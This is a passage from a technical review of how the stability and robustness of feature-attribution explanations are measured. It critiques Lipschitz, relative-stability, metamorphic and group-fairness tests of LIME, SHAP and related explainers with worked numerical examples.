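Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*, proposed measuring stability by how fast an explanation changes as the input moves. If $\Phi(x)$ is the explanation of input $x$, the local Lipschitz estimate is

$$\max_{\|x'-x\|\le r} \frac{\|\Phi(x)-\Phi(x')\|}{\|x-x'\|}$$

where $r$ is the size of the neighbourhood. Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, drop the denominator. Their max-sensitivity is the largest change in the explanation anywhere in the neighbourhood:

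$$\max_{\|x'-x\|\le r} \|\Phi(x)-\Phi(x')\|$$

It can never exceed $r$ times the Lipschitz value.

The function $f(x) = \max(0, 10(x-1))$ shows how the two measures behave. It is flat up to $x = 1$ and then rises with a slope of 10. The last two columns below use $x = 0.99$ and $r = 0.05$.

| Explainer | At 0.99 | At 1.01 | Max-sensitivity | Lipschitz value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0 | 10 | 10 | 1,000 |
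| SmoothGrad, noise of 0.1 | 4.6 | 5.4 | 2.0 | 40 |
| Integrated Gradients, zero baseline | 0 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 8 |
| Always returns 7 | 7 | 7 | 0 | 0 |

If the input were 0.999 instead, the gradient's max-sensitivity would still be 10, but its Lipschitz value would be 10,000. The Lipschitz value grows without limit as the input approaches a jump.

In practice, software estimates both maxima from randomly altered copies of the input. More copies can only raise the estimate, so scores from studies that used different numbers of copies are not comparable. Dai and colleagues average the change over five noisy copies instead. An average depends less on the number of copies, but it can hide a rare large change.

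### Relative stability and values near zero

Agarwal, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Stability for Attribution-based Explanations*, object that these measures take it for granted that the model behaves the same way on similar inputs. An explanation should change, they argue, when the model's behaviour does. They therefore proposed the three stability metrics that the OpenXAI suite uses. Relative input stability divides the percentage change in the explanation $e$ by the percentage change in the input:

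$$\mathrm{RIS} = \max_{x'} \frac{\left\|\dfrac{e_x - e_{x'}}{e_x}\right\|}{\max\left(\left\|\dfrac{x - x'}{x}\right\|,\ \epsilon_{\min}\right)}$$

Relative representation stability has the same numerator but divides by the percentage change in the network's internal values. Relative output stability divides by the change in the logits, $\|h(x) - h(x')\|$. All three use only altered inputs that the model puts in the same class as the original. A higher value means a less stable explanation.

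The team uses percentages because explainers return numbers on different scales. But dividing by an attribution near zero inflates small changes. If an attribution changes from (3, 1) to (3, 1.001), the numerator is 0.001. If it changes from (3, 0.001) to (3, 0.002), the numerator is 1, although the absolute change is the same and the feature hardly matters. If an attribution is exactly zero, the numerator is undefined. This happens with the gradient of $f$ at 0.99 and with any LIME explanation that has a cap on its number of non-zero coefficients.

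The denominator can also become too large, and the small constant $\epsilon_{\min}$ does not prevent this because it only stops the denominator from becoming too small. If an input feature is zero and its value in the altered copy is not, the percentage change in the input is infinite and the ratio is zero, which counts as perfect stability. Such features are common in datasets that store categories as columns of zeros and ones.

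Agarwal and colleagues tested six explainers and a random control on German Credit, COMPAS and Adult Income, using 100 inputs per dataset and 50 altered copies of each input. No explainer was completely stable. SmoothGrad did best on the representation and output stability metrics, by 12.7% on average, which is unsurprising because it averages over nearby inputs. The researchers also proved that relative input stability cannot exceed a multiple of relative representation stability. They call this limit tight, but it was on average 233% higher than the measured values.

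Ralinirina, Ralaivao and colleagues (2026), in *A Formal Methodological Framework for Auditing Robustness and Fidelity in Explainable AI*, measured how much explanations changed when they added noise to the input, using 253 records on food security in Madagascar. They rescaled each explanation to sum to 1, but for some inputs to a boosted-tree model, TreeSHAP (a fast version of SHAP for trees) gave every feature zero, so the rescaling divided by zero. Adding $10^{-10}$ to every attribution fixed the calculation, and SHAP then scored 0.978 out of 1 for robustness on this model, its highest score. But the fix turns an all-zero explanation into one that credits all 83 features equally. Because two such explanations count as identical, an explainer can raise its robustness score by giving every feature zero.

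### Shifting the input

In an early test of reliability, *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017) added a constant to the input data and adjusted the model so that its predictions stayed the same. The attributions from many explainers still changed. They proposed input invariance, the requirement that an explainer respond to a transformation of the input only as much as the model does.

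A linear model shows how this can happen. For $3x_1 + x_2$ at (1, 6), gradient times input is (3, 6). If someone adds 2 to the stored values of the first feature and adjusts the model to $3(x_1 - 2) + x_2$, the same case becomes (3, 6). The output is still 9 and the gradient is still (3, 1), but gradient times input is now (9, 6), which reverses the ranking of the features. The Integrated Gradients attribution with a zero baseline changes in the same way. If the user moves the baseline to (2, 0) along with the data, the attribution is still (3, 6).

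The failure therefore comes from treating zero as "absent" when it no longer means that. This is a useful warning for anyone who standardises data before explaining a model, but the problem is more with the choice of baseline than with Integrated Gradients itself.

### Retrained speech models

Comparing explanations across retrained models is harder, because the new model may work differently. Shen, Mohebbi and colleagues (2025), in *On the reliability of feature attribution methods for speech classification*, assumed that retrained models would work the same way. They fine-tuned the speech network wav2vec2 with nine random seeds for each task: identifying a speaker's gender, identifying the speaker, and recognising the action, object and location in a spoken command. All versions were at least 99% accurate on average and agreed on nearly every recording.

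For each pair of versions, the team measured how many of the top 20% of attributions fell in the same places. Random attributions would agree about 20% of the time. For most combinations of explainer and input type, agreement was below 60%, and LIME's was often barely above the random level. Integrated Gradients was generally the most reliable, with a median agreement of about 70% in its best case.

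The choice of explainer made more difference than the form of the input. The team had expected the form to matter, so they explained each network in terms of the raw sound wave, a spectrogram (the strength of each frequency over time) and the output of the network's first layers. Changing the unit that the explainer removed helped most. Agreement on the spoken commands was much higher when LIME and feature ablation removed whole words instead of 10-millisecond slices. Computing attributions for small slices and then averaging them over each word did not have this effect.

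Removing whole words did not make the explainers consistently reliable for gender or speaker identification. Shen and colleagues suggest that clues to gender and identity are spread over the whole recording and that different versions may rely on different clues. That is plausible, but it contradicts the assumption behind the test and would mean that low agreement is not a fault in the explainer.

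### Tests over equally good models

Spieker, Betten and Gotlieb (2026), in *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set*, also compare models of similar accuracy, but they check whether the models really behave differently. A Rashomon set is a collection of models that do about equally well on the same task. Metamorphic testing checks relations that should hold between several outputs, so it can be used to test software when nobody knows the correct output.

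The team trained 85 models on each of two datasets and kept those whose mean squared error was within 15% of the best. Sixteen models, all boosted trees, remained for California Housing, which has eight features for predicting house prices. Twenty-seven models, all boosted trees or forests, remained for Wine Quality, which has 11 chemical measurements of red wines. The team then shifted features by a fixed amount on 50 inputs per dataset and counted how often five relations failed for SHAP and LIME.

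| Relation that should hold | Housing: SHAP | Housing: LIME | Wine: SHAP | Wine: LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shifting the top feature moves the prediction more than shifting the bottom one | 6% | 6% | 26% | 20% |
| If two models share a top feature, shifting it moves both predictions the same way | 1% | 2% | 14% | 14% |
| If their top features differ, each model is more sensitive to its own | 76% | 72% | 66% | too few cases |
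| Shifting a feature with almost no attribution changes little | 33% | 30% | 28% | 26% |
| The effects of the top two features are in proportion to their attributions | 51% | 33% | 70% | 69% |

Both explainers broke the first relation less often than random attributions would, which is about half the time, so their attributions carried information about the models. They did much worse on the third relation, which requires two comparisons to be correct. If each comparison were a coin toss, the relation would fail 75% of the time, which is about how often it failed for SHAP and LIME on the housing data. Spieker and colleagues conclude that when explanations of equally good models differ, the difference often comes from the explainer.

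Such differences were uncommon. Under SHAP, two models had different top features in 10% of comparisons on the housing data and 12% on the wine data. Under LIME, the figures were 3% and less than 1%. The models might agree under LIME because one feature dominates in all of them, or because LIME hides differences between them. The team does not determine which. It would help to shift each feature in every model and check whether the same one always has the largest effect.

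### Stability is not faithfulness

The main objection to all these tests is that a stable explanation can be wrong. In the table for $f(x) = \max(0, 10(x-1))$, the explainer that always returns 7 is the most stable of the four, and the plain gradient is the least stable. But the gradient gives the exact slope at both inputs, and it jumps from 0 at $x = 0.99$ to 10 at $x = 1.01$ because the model's slope does.

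Stability and accuracy can also conflict in practice. *Evaluating Local Explanations using White-box Models* (2021) compared LIME, SHAP and a third explainer, LPI, on logistic regression and naive Bayes models, which are simple enough to provide correct explanations. LIME appeared to be the least robust of the three but the most accurate.

Stability and fidelity do not always conflict. Yeh and colleagues showed that careful smoothing can lower both an explanation's sensitivity and its infidelity. Suppose we measure infidelity for $f$ at 0.99 by moving the input up or down by 0.1. The gradient of 0 predicts no change in either direction and scores 0.41. SmoothGrad's 4.6 is wrong in both directions but by less, and scores 0.20. If the moves are only 0.001, the gradient scores exactly 0 and SmoothGrad slightly more. Sarpong and Commey describe the real tension as one between fidelity at a single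 point and average fidelity over a neighbourhood.

A score that combines stability with fidelity seems useful only if its fidelity measure works. Ralinirina and colleagues average the two into a "Trust Score". They interpret high fidelity as meaning that the prediction shifts when they remove the top features, but their formula, 1 minus the relative shift, gives a high value when the prediction stays the same. When they removed LIME's top three features from a neural network's inputs, fidelity was 0.984, so by the formula the prediction moved by only 1.6% on average. Removing SHAP's top three moved it by 16%. They took LIME's score as a sign that it had found important features, but by their formula SHAP's features mattered more. A constant explanation that named features the model ignores would get a perfect score for stability, and for fidelity too if the test removed only those features.

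### Is the explainer unstable, or the model?

Any variation between repeated runs on the same model and input must come from the explainer. Judging the other two kinds of instability also requires knowing how much the correct explanation changed.

One way to look for the source of instability is to compare explanations with those for a simpler model. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola found that LIME and SHAP were stable for a linear classifier but varied considerably between neighbouring inputs for a small neural network. Bansal and colleagues got steadier heatmaps from robust networks. Together, these results suggest that much of the instability comes from the model, but they are not conclusive, because a curved function is also harder for LIME to approximate.

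A more precise approach is to calculate how much the explanation could change if the explainer added no instability. *Analyzing Explainer Robustness via Probabilistic Lipschitzness of Prediction Functions* (2022) proves such a limit for exact SHAP values. If a model's output changes by at most $L$ times the distance between inputs, the SHAP values change by at most $2\sqrt{d}\,L$ times that distance, where $d$ is the number of features and distances are Euclidean. The theorem also covers models that meet the condition for most, but not all, pairs of inputs. For $f$, with $L = 10$ and one feature, the SHAP value can change by at most 0.4 between 0.99 and 1.01. With a zero baseline, it changes by 0.1. If a program reported a change above 0.4, the excess would have to come from sampling error or a bug. With 100 features the limit is ten times looser, so most real problems would stay within it.

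*Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations* (2021) gives a similar limit for SmoothGrad and C-LIME, equal to the model's largest gradient divided by twice the standard deviation of the noise. For $f$ with a noise standard deviation of 0.1, the limit is 50, not far above the 40 in the table. The limit falls as the noise grows, so a user can make SmoothGrad as stable as desired by adding noise, which makes the explanation describe a wider neighbourhood.

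The plain gradient has no limit of this kind, because it depends on the model's slope, which can jump while the output barely changes. Relative output stability has a weakness for the same reason. Between 1.0001 and 0.9999, the output of $f$ changes by 0.001 and the gradient falls from 10 to 0. The gradient is correct at both points, but it counts as extremely unstable under this metric. A fair test would compare the change in the explanation with the change in whatever the explainer is supposed to measure.

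When explanations differ between retrained models, the cause could be the explainer, the models, or both. A good study would repeat each explanation on each model to measure the explainer's noise, then alter the same input features for both models and compare their responses. If the models respond alike but their explanations differ by more than the noise, the explainer is causing the difference. Shen and colleagues report neither check, so LIME's low agreement could come from its random sampling, differences between the networks, or both.

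Spieker and colleagues come closest, since they measure how the models respond. But they test SHAP and LIME with the same small shifts, whose effect SHAP does not measure. In the earlier linear example, $3x_1 + x_2$ at (1, 6), SHAP correctly ranks $x_2$ first, although shifting $x_1$ moves the output three times as far as the same shift in $x_2$. SHAP would therefore break the first relation without being wrong. The team warns that a violation is not necessarily the explainer's failure. Replacing features with typical values would have been a fairer test of SHAP.

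### Reliability across groups of people

An explainer with a good average score may still work less well for some groups than for others. Suppose a diagnostic model wrongly relies on the name of the hospital, and its explanations show this for men but not for women. Doctors would then catch more of the model's errors for men than for women.

Dai and colleagues looked for such differences by sex in German Credit and a student performance dataset, and by race in COMPAS. They tested six explainers on a logistic regression and a neural network, and repeated the tests on five random splits of the data. Of 162 combinations of explainer, model, dataset and metric, 30 (18.5%) showed a statistically significant difference between groups.

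| Metric | Significant differences |
|---|---|
| Agreement with the model's coefficients | 2 of 18 |
| Prediction gap when unimportant features change | 11 of 36 |
| Number of features in the explanation | 11 of 36 |
| Stability under input noise | 5 of 36 |
| Consistency between runs | 1 of 36 |

The rate of significant results was highest for Integrated Gradients (33.3%) and SHAP (29.6%) and lowest for MAPLE (3.7%). In total, 30 of the 162 tests were significant, well above the roughly five expected by chance if the tests were independent. They were not independent, because explainers that pick the same features get the same scores and the five splits reuse the same people. According to the paper's text, 80% of the stability differences were in neural networks, but its table shows three out of five.

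Differences between groups are not always faults in the explanations. Dai and colleagues note that explanations for one group may involve more features because the model uses more features for that group. Both differences in agreement with the coefficients came from SHAP and Integrated Gradients, which multiply a linear model's coefficients by feature values. Their agreement with the coefficients alone can therefore differ between groups just because the groups' feature values differ.

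Dhaini, Erdogan and colleagues (2025), in *Gender Bias in Explainability*, found differences far more often in language models. They applied six explainers and seven metrics to five models, and 72.4% of 5,040 combinations showed a significant difference between male and female texts. In 54.8%, the difference was also at least 0.2 standard deviations, conventionally a small effect. The two studies' rates are not comparable because Dai and colleagues compared five averages per group, while Dhaini and colleagues compared individual texts' scores, making small differences much easier to detect.

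Much of the evidence comes from GECO, a set of sentence pairs that differ only in gendered words, such as "she" and "he". The model must identify the gender. Sensitivity to small input changes differed by at least 0.2 standard deviations in 85% of runs on GECO, compared with 45% on a text version of COMPAS and 42% on sentences about stereotypes. Dhaini and colleagues also trained two models from scratch on GECO alone, so the models could not have absorbed bias from other text. More than 80% of the results still showed a significant difference, so they conclude that the explainers themselves contribute to it.

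The experiment does not fully support this conclusion, because balanced training data do not force a network to treat the two genders symmetrically. The network could learn to answer "female" unless it sees a male word, and would be right every time. Deleting "he" from a male sentence would then change the prediction, while deleting "she" from a female sentence would change nothing. Comprehensiveness would be high for male sentences and zero for female ones, whichever words the explainer picked. The team's results are consistent with this, since different explainers for the same model often favoured the same gender on the faithfulness metrics. Neither study included random attributions as a control. If random attributions showed the same gap between groups, the gap would come at least partly from the model or the metric.
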